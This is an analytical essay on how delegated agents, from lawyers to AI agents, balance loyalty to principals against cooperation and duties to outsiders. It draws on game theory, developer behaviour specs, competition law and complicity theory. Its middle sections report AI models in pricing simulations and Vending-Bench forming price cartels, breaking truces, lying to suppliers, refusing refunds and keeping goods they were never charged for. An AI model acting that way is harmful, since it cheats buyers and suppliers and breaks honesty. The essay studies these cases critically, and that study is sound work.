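Human lawyers have long faced the problem of loyal agents, and some offer clients restraint as a service. Gilson and Mnookin, in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), ask whether lawyers make disputes worse or help resolve them. Two clients may both save money if their lawyers exchange information openly, but each may do better by obstructing the other. The clients don't trust each other enough to cooperate, but they might be able to trust each other's lawyers.

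In Gilson and Mnookin's model, some lawyers have a reputation for cooperating and will not give it up for one client. Each client announces a choice of lawyer before the case begins. A client who chose a cooperative lawyer can switch if the other side hires an aggressive one, but after that, neither client can switch.

With the booking game's payoffs, a client who starts with a cooperative lawyer gets 3 if the other client does too. If the other client hires an aggressive lawyer, the first client switches to an aggressive lawyer and gets 1, the same as if they had started with one. Choosing a cooperative lawyer therefore never leaves a client worse off. This choice works like the joint conditional promise in Parfit's argument, except that the lawyer's reputation makes the promise believable.

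A lawyer who refuses, once the case is under way, to use a trick that would help the client need not be disloyal, because the client hired the lawyer partly for such refusals. An aggressive lawyer would have been free to use the trick but would have faced an opponent who could use it too.

The model depends on lawyers' reputations surviving pressure from clients. A client who supplies much of a lawyer's income may be able to get the lawyer to make an exception. Clients can also replace a lawyer mid-case, though this costs money and warns the other side. The opposite danger is that two lawyers who often meet will care more about their own good relations than about either client's claim, which would make their cooperation a real conflict of interest. A lawyer anxious to avoid that suspicion may fight harder than the client's interests require.

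Croson and Mnookin tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (1997). As the theory predicted, the chance to choose cooperative agents made principals more likely to cooperate with each other. This is good evidence that people will use such agents when they are available, but weaker evidence about real litigation, where clients must find out for themselves whether a lawyer's reputation is deserved.

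Collaborative law builds the commitment into a contract. Stuart Webb, a family lawyer in Minnesota, developed the practice in 1990, mainly for divorces. Both spouses and their lawyers agree to negotiate openly, and if either spouse takes the dispute to court, both lawyers must withdraw. Each spouse then has to pay a new lawyer to learn the case, and the original lawyers can't earn fees from the lawsuit.

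The withdrawal rule can also hurt the client it is meant to help. A wealthy spouse can threaten to end the talks, knowing that the other cannot afford a second lawyer. Ethics committees disagreed about whether a lawyer could accept these terms. In 2007 Colorado's committee objected to lawyers making such an agreement with the opposing party, because a duty to that party could conflict with their duty to the client. Later that year the American Bar Association's committee approved the practice, as long as the client gives informed consent to having a lawyer who will not represent them in court. Its reasoning fits the authorisation reading well.

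Practitioners have reported that more than four in five collaborative divorces end in a settlement. But couples who choose the process are probably more willing to settle in the first place, and many ordinary divorces settle too, so the figure does not show how much the withdrawal rule adds.

*The Case for Cooperation*, published by the Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, argues more broadly that opposing lawyers who must exchange large amounts of electronic evidence can be candid with each other and still be zealous advocates. It adds that without such candour, litigation will become too expensive for the parties to resolve their disputes on the merits. This argument is persuasive where cooperation saves each client money in the case at hand. In a true dilemma, a lawyer would also need the client's consent or a commitment from the other side.

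### What do developers tell AI agents?

Two major developers of AI agents also put faithfulness to principals first, while limiting what an agent may do to other people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model Claude to think and behave. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Under the constitution, Claude should also care about people who are not its principals. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests.

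Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but it need not follow their instructions and can treat hostile ones with suspicion. This would let Ana's agent refuse to deceive Ben's while still bargaining for Ana, but it does not settle whether the agent should hold back. Anthropic also suggests asking what policies one would want a broader class of agents in a similar situation to follow. That is close to the Kantian question, but Anthropic offers it as one aid to ethical judgment and does not say that Claude should answer it by considering only its principal's payoff.

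OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment where instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected and to social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

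The rule on side effects is the most relevant to the booking game. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that under the new version, GPT needs explicit and specific permission before causing side effects that harm others beyond what social norms accept. Flooding helps Ana by clogging the system for everyone else, so if it breaks those norms, her agent should hold back unless she expressly tells it to flood. This produces restraint without team reasoning or Kantian optimization.

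The protection has limits. The rule used to sit at the top level of the Model Spec, which no instruction can override, but OpenAI moved it to a level that users can override. Ana can therefore authorise flooding within the firmer limits elsewhere in the document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, regretted the change but reported an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference. The default also depends on what other agents do. If almost everyone on a system floods, flooding may no longer exceed what the norms accept, so agents that follow the rule could remain stuck in that situation.

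OpenAI is wary of agents that rely on what their principals would have authorised. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, GPT should consider how a user might respond to information or further thought, and may raise consequences the user has overlooked. But it should not treat the decision it predicts as one the user has already made. Ana's agent should therefore tell her what happens when both agents flood and let her choose. This is also the safest course under the law of agency.

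A GPT model should not adopt Regan's aim on its own initiative either. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the reorganisation, OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". An agent could still do its part in a plan that helps everyone if its principals have told it to. But these documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

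### Letting the principals arrange it

If the principals secure cooperation themselves, their agents can stay loyal in an ordinary sense. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study principals who jointly change the instructions they give their agents. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the agents would have played. The principals don't have to predict how their agents will play or agree on who should get the better deal.

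Suppose both agents want the same long appointment, and each can insist or yield. If only one insists, its principal gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, the system divides the appointment and each principal gets 1. If both insist, the system suspends their accounts and each principal gets −3. The game has two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other yields, and each principal prefers the one in which its own agent insists. In a third equilibrium, each agent insists with probability one quarter.

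Now suppose the system offers a shorter suspension, with a loss of only 1 for each principal, if Ana and Ben both sign up for it. The smaller loss makes insisting less risky. In the new equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each insists half the time, and both principals end up worse off on average despite the shorter suspension.

Ana and Ben can avoid this by accepting the shorter suspension and instructing their agents to choose as they would have if the longer one still applied. If both agents would have insisted, each principal now loses 1 instead of 3, and all other outcomes stay the same.

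| Arrangement | Chance that each agent insists | Chance of a suspension | Average payoff for each principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long suspension | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.75 |
| Short suspension, agents respond to it | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Short suspension, agents choose as before | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.875 |

The averages describe only the equilibria in which the agents behave alike. The improvement is safe because it would also hold if the agents played differently.

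But the instructions have to bind both sides. If Ben secretly told his agent about the shorter suspension while Ana's agent still insisted one time in four, Ben's agent would always insist. Ben would average 1.25 and Ana −0.25. Each principal therefore needs a way to verify the other's instructions, so the assurance problem returns. In the booking game, principals who could verify and enforce instructions could order both agents to hold back. Safe Pareto improvements are more useful when the principals disagree about which deal is best and only want to make conflict less damaging.

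Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions. Kantian optimizers can violate this assumption, since their choice may depend on how they describe or measure the actions.

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), Oliver Sourbut, Lewis Hammond and Harriet Wood study games in which several principals each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents then interact. They separate problems of control, where an agent fails to act as its own principal would want, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together. They divide both into alignment, or how similar the parties' preferences are, and capability, or how well the agents satisfy those preferences.

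The booking game shows why the principals have to attend to both control and cooperation. When two perfectly loyal and capable agents both flood, cooperation has failed even though each principal's control is intact. The partial altruists described earlier, which give the other principal's interests half weight, both hold back, although they match their own principals' interests less closely.

Ana would have good reason to choose such an agent if Ben had to choose one too. If he did not, each of them would do better with an agent that cared only about its own principal. They would then face the booking game themselves when choosing their agents, unless each could see and respond to the other's choice.

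## Who belongs to the team, and what is owed to outsiders?

Principals who get their agents to cooperate may harm outsiders by doing so. Suppose Ana and Ben sell the same product, and each has an agent that sets the price. Their payoffs are the same as in the booking game, but holding back now means keeping the price high, and flooding means cutting it. The buyers get 8 if both prices are low, 5 if one is low and 2 if neither is.

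| | Ana gets | Ben gets | Buyers get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents price high | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Only Ana's agent prices low | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Only Ben's agent prices low | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Both agents price low | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

A price cut gains the agent's own principal 1 point and reduces the other seller's payoff by 3, just as flooding did. In the booking game, congestion destroyed those 3 points. Here they go to the buyers, so each price cut raises the total by 1. The sellers' best joint plan is therefore the worst of the four for sellers and buyers combined.

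An agent that knows only the sellers' payoffs cannot tell whether their cooperation harms outsiders. Two fishing fleets that agree to spare a shared stock could have the same payoffs as a cartel, a group of competitors that agree not to compete. Cooperation between Parfit's prisoners also affects outsiders. If both stay silent, each serves 8 fewer years than if both confess, but they committed a crime together and the public may want them in prison for longer.

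### Whose payoffs does each remedy count?

Parfit defines self-defeat for all members of some group, and any group will do. Loyalty is self-defeating for the two sellers' agents, so R1 tells both to keep prices high. Under R2, a seller who undercuts the other even looks like a free-rider. But if we add a third agent that acts for the buyers, loyalty is no longer self-defeating, because high prices would leave the buyers with 2 instead of 8. R1 then no longer applies. A follower of Parfit could still condemn the cartel, since his revision changes only the priority that agents give their own principals and leaves the rest of common-sense morality in place. The rest of that morality would then have to explain what is wrong with a high price, which is neither a lie nor a theft. (Theory N would count the buyers directly.)

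Sugden asks whether a plan benefits each member of the team. For a team of two sellers, high prices pass, since each seller gets 3 and could guarantee itself only 1. If the buyers are members too, neither common price passes, because high prices give the buyers only their guaranteed 2 and low prices give each seller only its guaranteed 1. A plan in which each agent independently prices high with probability *p* would pass for any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, since each seller would average 1 + 2*p* and the buyers 8 − 6*p*, which gives all three more than their guarantees.

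If Ana's agent is a Kantian optimizer, it prices high, because she gets 3 when both sellers price high and 1 when both price low. The buyers set no price, so they are not players, and Roemer's theorem establishes efficiency only for the players. One could include the buyers by imagining that chance assigned the roles, as Roemer suggests for games with different roles. If Ana were equally likely to be either seller or the buyers, she would get 2.67 on average from high prices and 3.33 from low ones, so her agent would cut its price. But if the lottery included only the two sellers, her agent would still price high.

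Only Regan's theory protects the buyers without any addition. His cooperators want the best consequences for everyone, including people who have no part in the plan. If the total measures how good the consequences are, both agents should cut their prices. The theory also makes it easy to separate who takes part in a plan from whose payoffs count in judging it, so buyers can matter to the sellers' agents without joining their team.

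### Is a cartel a failure of reasoning?

For Bacharach and Sugden, what is rational depends on who the agent is. If two agents see themselves as a team of sellers and want the best result for the sellers, the team is the agent, and it makes no mistake by keeping prices high. The fault seems to lie in who is on the team rather than in how it reasons. Only someone who already thinks the buyers should count, as Regan does, can say that the agents reasoned badly by overlooking most of the consequences.

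Making agents better at team reasoning will therefore not prevent cartels and may produce more of them. Bacharach thought people are more likely to identify with a group when individual reasoning leaves all its members worse off, which is the sellers' position. Buyers are usually scattered and may not even know that the sellers have an arrangement, so nothing similar leads the sellers to think of buyers as part of their group.

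Ordinary loyalty, by contrast, benefits the buyers. An agent that does its best for its own seller, taking the other seller's price as given, cuts its price, and the buyers get 8. Competition policy relies on sellers remaining in this dilemma.

However, real cartels may not involve team reasoning. If the sellers meet every day, a loyal agent may keep its price high today only because the other agent would retaliate tomorrow.

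### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Emilio Calvano and colleagues found this pattern in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They had programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation and gradually settles on the best ones. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, two competing programs typically earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the old level. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing collusion between AI agents, adds that the stability of such collusion depends on timing and on what the programs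 can observe.

Language models do not need such long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two agents built on GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the recent prices and its own profits, could leave notes for later rounds, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, but the agents soon charged more than competitive prices. Small differences in wording had a large effect. Agents charged less when told that undercutting a competitor usually sells more goods. In their notes, the agents often warned against starting a price war, and the researchers found evidence that this concern helped keep prices up.

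Agents can also coordinate by dividing up markets instead of raising prices. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memory each specialised in different goods across several markets, without sending one another any messages. The post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* reports on simulated eight-round auctions in which agents could message one another. Every model tested used the message channel to agree on price floors, although no prompt had suggested it.

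### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

In a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, several AI models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email one another, and each tries to make more money than the rest. Results from three sets of games in 2026 varied a great deal depending on which models played.

| Published | Games | Models | Price agreements |
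|---|---|---|---|
| June | 5 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started all of them, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | 6 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined agreements in every game |
| September | 4 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

The June results come from *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a report by Andon Labs, which built the simulation. Because five games is a small sample, the company also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Part of the difference may be that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

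Fable 5 could identify price-fixing as wrong. In one game it called the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization". In some of its reasoning, it also recognized that the customers were simulated, which makes the games weaker evidence of how it would treat real buyers.

The July games included a price agreement that quickly collapsed. The models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, writes that Sol cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. Its profit on each bottle fell from 65 cents to 64, so it needed to sell only about 2% more bottles to come out ahead. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, that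 Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight and that it sent Sol an angry email. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

Opus 5 was no more reliable. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it broke truces with its rivals 11 times, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so twice and Kimi K3 once. It also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. Management answered every complaint with the same automatic reply and never intervened, so an agent had little to fear from breaking the law or a truce.

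In the September games, none of the models colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. This is a clear change from Opus 5, and it suggests that giving capable models a profit target does not inevitably produce cartels. But the models did not show a general concern for outsiders. All three lied to suppliers, Opus 5.5 refused refunds to customers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for.

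### Two ways to protect outsiders

A team could include everyone its plan affects. With the buyers included, all four joint plans are Pareto efficient, so the choice among them depends on the team's objective. A team that maximized the total payoff would price low, but one that maximized the smallest of the three payoffs would still price high, because the smallest payoff is then 2 instead of 1. (This comparison treats all the buyers as one party, which is debatable.) Plans also affect suppliers, employees and competitors, and an agent can hardly identify them all or find out what they stand to lose. If it gave them all equal weight, it would no longer be a loyal agent.

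Alternatively, a team could stay small and reject any plan that harms outsiders. This is less demanding for the agents, but they need a baseline for measuring harm. High prices leave the buyers 6 worse off than low prices, but possibly better off than if the product did not exist. The sellers would prefer the second comparison. The natural baseline is what would happen if each agent reasoned individually, because that is what the joint plan replaces.

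Even with this baseline, a strict ban on harm would block too much. An agreement to protect a fish stock raises the price of fish this season, though without it there may be no fish later. When two governments end an arms race, weapons manufacturers lose money, but hardly anyone thinks they should have a veto. The rule must specify which losses outsiders have a right to complain about, and none of the four remedies does this.

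The two games differ in where the members' gain comes from. In the booking game, restraint raises the two principals' combined payoff from 2 to 6 by saving points that flooding would have destroyed. In the pricing game, restraint also raises the combined payoff from 2 to 6, but the buyers lose 6 to provide those 4 points. The sellers could not compensate the buyers for that loss and still come out ahead. If the payoffs are in money, however, the buyers could pay the sellers to compete. They might pay each seller 2.5 to keep its price low, much as shoppers pay an annual fee to belong to a discount club. Each seller would then get 3.5 and the buyers would get 3, so all of them would do better than under the cartel.

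An agent could therefore reject any joint plan whose members could not afford to compensate the outsiders they harm. This test would rule out this cartel, but a plan can pass it and still be unfair. If high prices cost the buyers only 3, the sellers could afford to compensate them but might not do so. Where outsiders have a right to what they lose, the plan should include compensation.

### What does competition law allow?

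An agent could also let the law draw the team's boundary, which keeps the sellers from drawing it themselves. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and American courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal without asking whether it did any good. The same rule applies when competitors fix prices through software. *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's review of July to September, reports that the Justice Department is applying the act in full to conduct through new technology. A department official told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go.

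Many of the current American cases involve competitors that use the same software. Guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City sued the hotels and Cendyn, the company behind a pricing program called Rainmaker. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026), the guests allege that the program combined the hotels' private data on prices and occupancy and recommended a price to each hotel. The hotels could set their own prices but allegedly followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. On July 29, 2026, a federal appeals court found the claim plausible, reasoning that competitors can use software to coordinate prices without communicating directly. The ruling did not establish that the hotels had broken the law.

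Morrison Foerster reports that the Justice Department has also reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case over RealPage, whose software recommends rents, and that several states are separately pursuing RealPage and three landlords. PYMNTS's *McDonald's Lawsuit Joins Widespread Legal Challenges to AI Pricing Algorithms* (2026) reports that a federal antitrust suit against McDonald's joined these disputes in October.

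European Union law forbids both agreements and looser "concerted practices" that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under a company's control, which makes the company liable for what the algorithm does. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the administrator of a shared booking system had announced a cap on the discounts that travel agencies could offer. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the announcement could count as participants in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it.

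The Commission's more recent guidelines, adopted on September 3, 2026, cover abuse of a dominant position. According to *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an article from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, shared pricing algorithms can now support a finding that several companies dominate a market together. But the guidelines concern conduct that shuts out competitors, so high prices alone would not violate them.

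Both legal systems leave a gap, because they generally allow a company to watch its competitors' prices and adjust its own. Calvano's programs reached high prices without anything that looks like an agreement, and Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. Team reasoning and Kantian optimization could widen this gap, since they can lead agents to the same plan without any communication. If Ana and Ben independently buy agents that reason in one of these ways, both may charge high prices although neither seller has agreed to anything. But if the agents first published commitments or paid deposits to assure each other, a court could treat these as evidence of an agreement. An agent that only obeys the law may therefore still take part in something very like a cartel, as long as it doesn't communicate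 with the other agents.

The law can also prevent agreements that would help outsiders. Some AI companies want antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits to AI development. Such limits might make the public safer, but companies could also use them to avoid competing. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has questioned whether the companies are sincere.

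Under European law's general test for such cases, an agreement is exempt if it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and does not eliminate competition. Ana and Ben's cartel would fail because it gives buyers nothing in return for higher prices. An agreement to preserve a fishery might pass. A pricing agent will rarely have the evidence about buyers needed to apply the test, so it should refuse to coordinate prices with competitors and refer to its principal any other joint plan that could harm outsiders.

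## May a joint plan require an agent to do what it may not do alone?

A joint plan may harm no outsider and still require an agent to break a moral rule. Many people think it is wrong to lie even when the lie does no damage, and even when it would stop other people from lying. If they are right, the rule against lying is an agent-relative constraint, which forbids an agent to do something even if doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind by others. Hammerton's example is a ban on killing an innocent person that holds even when killing one is the only way to stop others from killing several. Under the rule against lying, each agent aims not to tell lies itself, rather than to keep the total number of lies as low as possible.

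Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents could do better than mutual restraint by deceiving a third customer, Cara. Ana's agent would tell Cara that the clinic is closed on Friday. Ben's agent would then book the Friday slots she would have taken and share them with Ana. Cara would find an equally good appointment elsewhere, so she would be deceived but otherwise no worse off.

| Joint plan | Ana gets | Ben gets | Lies |
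|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 1 | 1 | None |
| Honest plan | 3 | 3 | None |
| Deceptive plan | 5 | 5 | One, by Ana's agent |

### Three ways to treat the lie

The agents could remove every plan that contains a forbidden act before they rank the rest. They would then choose the honest plan, however much the lie would gain.

They could instead rank all the plans and subtract a penalty, *c*, for the lie. If they want the highest total, the deceptive plan scores 10 − *c* and the honest plan scores 6, so Ana's agent should lie if *c* is less than 4. But if the rule is "*I* must not lie", the penalty seems to apply to Ana's agent alone. Suppose *c* is 3 and each agent ranks the plans by its own principal's payoff, minus the penalty for any lie it tells. Ana's agent prefers the honest plan, because 5 − 3 is less than 3. Ben's agent tells no lie, so it prefers the deceptive plan, as does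 a team that wants the highest total. A fixed penalty is also easier to outweigh in a larger team. If one lie gains 2 for every principal, a penalty of 100 is too small to prevent it once there are 51 principals.

Finally, the agents could let the joint plan override the constraint, so that Ana's agent may lie because the lie is part of the best plan for the pair. Agreement sometimes makes an act permissible. For example, Ana's agent may not normally read Ben's calendar, but it may do so under a joint plan that Ben has accepted. But Ana and Ben can waive only their own rights, not Cara's. If neither of them may lie to her, agreeing with each other doesn't give them permission to, so they have none to pass on to their agents.

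Parfit's revision is the only one of the four theories that already contains the constraint, because it leaves most of common-sense morality in place. Parfit uses "aim" broadly enough to cover constraints, so that a theory that totally forbids five kinds of act gives each person the aim of never acting in those ways. Ana's agent therefore has the aim that Ana does well and the aim that it does not lie. The honest plan serves both aims, but the deceptive plan sacrifices the second to the first. An absolute ban on lying would rule out the deceptive plan, while a more moderate common-sense morality would count the lie as a reason against it.

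Regan's cooperators look only at consequences, so they would choose the deceptive plan unless they thought lies bad in themselves. Parfit points out that a consequentialist can think this. But then two lies are worse than one, so an agent should tell one lie to prevent two. On Regan's theory, lying can therefore count against a plan, but there can be no constraint against it.

The deceptive plan is better for both principals, so team reasoning permits the lie unless somebody adds a rule against it. A team could exclude the plan by treating forbidden acts as unavailable. In Sugden's version, an honest agent could also refuse to endorse team reasoning and stay out of the team.

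Kantian optimization permits the lie too, although Kant used a lying promise as an example of what his principle forbids. Only Ana's agent can deceive Cara, so the agents again have to imagine that chance assigned the roles. Each would then want whoever gets that role to lie, because 5 is more than 3.

### When only the lie would help

Now suppose the honest plan is unavailable, so the agents must either deceive Cara or leave each principal with 1.

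| Treatment | Choice if the honest plan is available | Choice if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Remove forbidden plans | Honest plan, 3 each | No coordination, 1 each |
| Subtract *c* from the total | Deceptive plan if *c* is below 4 | Deceptive plan if *c* is below 8 |
| Let the plan override the constraint | Deceptive plan, 5 each | Deceptive plan, 5 each |

If *c* is between 4 and 8, the agents lie only when they have no honest way to cooperate. Many people think about small lies similarly.

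Removing the deceptive plan now leaves each principal worse off by 4, but the constraint against lying isn't self-defeating in Parfit's sense. A theory is self-defeating only if the aims of *each* agent are worse achieved when all follow it, and Ana's agent would fail in its aim of not lying if both agents gave up the constraint. Ana loses out because her agent is honest, just as she would if it turned down a profitable lie when acting alone.

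Perhaps the pair ought to carry out the plan even though Ana's agent ought not to do its part. Dietz (2021) argues in *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity* that such conflicts are possible. Two people are about to rescue two strangers when one learns that her child is in danger. Dietz thinks the pair ought to rescue the strangers and the parent ought to save her child. If the pair and the parent both recognise this, they cannot both be fully rational. The pair can intend the rescue only if the parent intends to do her part, and she cannot rationally intend that while also intending to save her child. Weighing the two sets of reasons does not help, because no single agent has both.

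Dietz considers a rule under which groups disregard any action that a member has decisive reason not to join. On the most natural version of this rule, the pair would not have to consider any reason to save the strangers. Dietz replies that they surely ought to save the strangers rather than spend the day playing checkers.

This objection does not seem to rule out removing deceptive plans. Ana's and Ben's agents still have a reason to want 5 for each principal, and so to look for an honest way to get it. The cases also differ because only the parent has a special obligation to her child, whereas the rule against lying binds every agent. If the two booking agents together count as one agent, as team reasoners suppose, that agent would be lying to Cara. Dietz's conflict would be more likely to arise if Ana's agent alone had promised to tell Cara about free slots.

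### When agents can keep more promises by helping each other

Constraints can themselves produce a dilemma. Parfit writes that "Deontologists can face Each-We Dilemmas," which have the same structure as the booking game. Deontologists think that some acts are required or forbidden even when breaking the rule would have better consequences. In the dilemmas Parfit has in mind, people can either carry out some of their own duties or enable others to carry out more of theirs.

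Suppose each of two booking agents has promised replies to three customers by five o'clock and has one hour left. Each could spend the hour answering its first customer or preparing records that the other agent needs, which would let that agent answer its own remaining two customers at once. The table shows how many promises each agent keeps.

| | Ben's agent answers its own customer | Ben's agent helps |
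|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent answers its own customer** | Ana's agent 1, Ben's agent 1 | Ana's agent 3, Ben's agent 0 |
| **Ana's agent helps** | Ana's agent 0, Ben's agent 3 | Ana's agent 2, Ben's agent 2 |

Each agent keeps one more promise by answering its own customer, whatever the other does. If both do so, they keep one promise each, although they could have kept two each by helping each other. A rule that excludes every plan in which an agent breaks a promise it could have kept would exclude mutual help, since each agent would be neglecting its first customer. Here the rule does seem to bring self-defeat back. Forcehimes and Semrau's case of the two killers and their drugs has the same structure. Parfit's revision implies that in both cases the agents should ideally help each other, and that each should help if the other will.

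A deontologist could reply that each agent's aim is only to avoid breaking promises it could have kept. Neither agent can answer its other two customers without help, so an agent that answers the first does nothing wrong and fully achieves this aim. Fullhart takes Parfit's "aims" to be a theory's standard for ranking outcomes. If that is right, a constraint that forbids acts without ranking outcomes gives agents no aim that could be defeated.

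This reply keeps the constraint consistent, but it leaves four customers without an answer instead of two. Under mutual help, the agents deliberately neglect two customers, who can still complain that the agents kept promises to others at their expense. The agents could ask these two to release them from their promises, and if both agree, no one breaks a promise. Even without a release, mutual help seems better when the promises are this minor, so agents should not automatically reject every plan that includes a broken promise.

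Parfit (2016) later considered a larger change for cases of serious harm. Under what he called omnipersonal principles, an agent should act so that all the relevant agents together harm as few people as possible. The two killers would exchange drugs, because together they would kill two children instead of four. But such a principle may require someone to do harm so that others do less, and a constraint forbids doing harm for that reason.

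### Who shares the blame?

In the plan to deceive Cara, Ben's agent only books slots that are open to anyone. A rule that covers only the agent's own acts would let it take part.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for what a group does even if their own contribution made no difference. Pauer-Studer (2018) explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that Kutz bases this on participatory intentions, which are individual intentions to help achieve a collective end. Someone with such an intention can say "We did it." A team reasoner has this kind of intention. Ben's agent books the Friday slots because that is its part in the plan, so by Kutz's standard it shares the blame for the lie. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend the principle to anyone who participates knowingly.

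Kutz gives the example of Miriam, who leans towards pacifism but works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department pays for and may use in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she could not sincerely keep denying her part in it. Pauer-Studer objects that some people are very good at deceiving themselves. She would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her role is coherent, given the aims and rules of the organisation she works for. With software agents, whose intentions may be hard to establish, this test is easier to apply than Kutz's. For example, if Ben's agent made a booking because it had agreed to the lie, "I only booked free slots" is a poor description of what it did.

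Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their earlier book, defines complicity more narrowly. On their account, people who cooperate in a wrong are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. Complicity is a secondary contribution to *someone else's* wrong that at least potentially helps to cause it. If the two agents planned the deception together, Ben's agent is a co-principal. If Ben's agent only gave Ana's agent the clinic's timetable, knowing what it was for, it is complicit. If it noticed the free slots afterwards and booked them, it contributed nothing to the deception.

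According to *What is complicity?*, a set of notes on the book, Lepora and Goodin calculate an accomplice's blame as

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

An accomplice is responsible only if it knew, or could and should have known, that it was contributing to a wrong (Lepora and Goodin 2013). If Ben's agent had no way to learn about the lie, both terms are zero. If it knew and shared the purpose, it deserves some blame even for a tiny contribution. A team reasoner can rarely plead ignorance, because it must know the whole plan to rank it. An agent that receives only its own instructions from a coordinator has a better excuse, unless it should have asked what the others were doing.

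So an agent that wants to avoid complicity must reject plans in which *any* member does something forbidden. Lepora and Goodin think contributing to a wrong may still be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good, but better appointments for Ana and Ben are hardly a good of that kind.

### Whose integrity is at stake?

Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but needs work. He is offered a job in a weapons laboratory, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic scientist will take the job. Utilitarians would apparently have to tell George to accept. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Williams objected that this advice ignores the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do. The advice also treats George's deepest convictions as one more preference to weigh against everyone else's, which Williams considered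 an attack on George's integrity.

The point about responsibility applies to agents who act for others. A lawyer who lies for a client has still lied. The client's instructions make the client responsible too, but they do not clear the lawyer. An order may excuse an agent afterwards, but a review of Gregory Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* points out that people deciding whether to become accomplices need to know whether doing so would be justified.

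The point about convictions is weaker for an agent, because its job is to advance somebody else's projects. Ana need not accept worse appointments just because her agent finds a harmless plan distasteful. It is also unclear whether a software agent has convictions of the kind Williams meant. But it has a reason not to lie even without them, because the lie would wrong Cara. Ana's integrity is also at stake, since her agent would be lying on her behalf.

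### AI agents that copy a teammate's cheat

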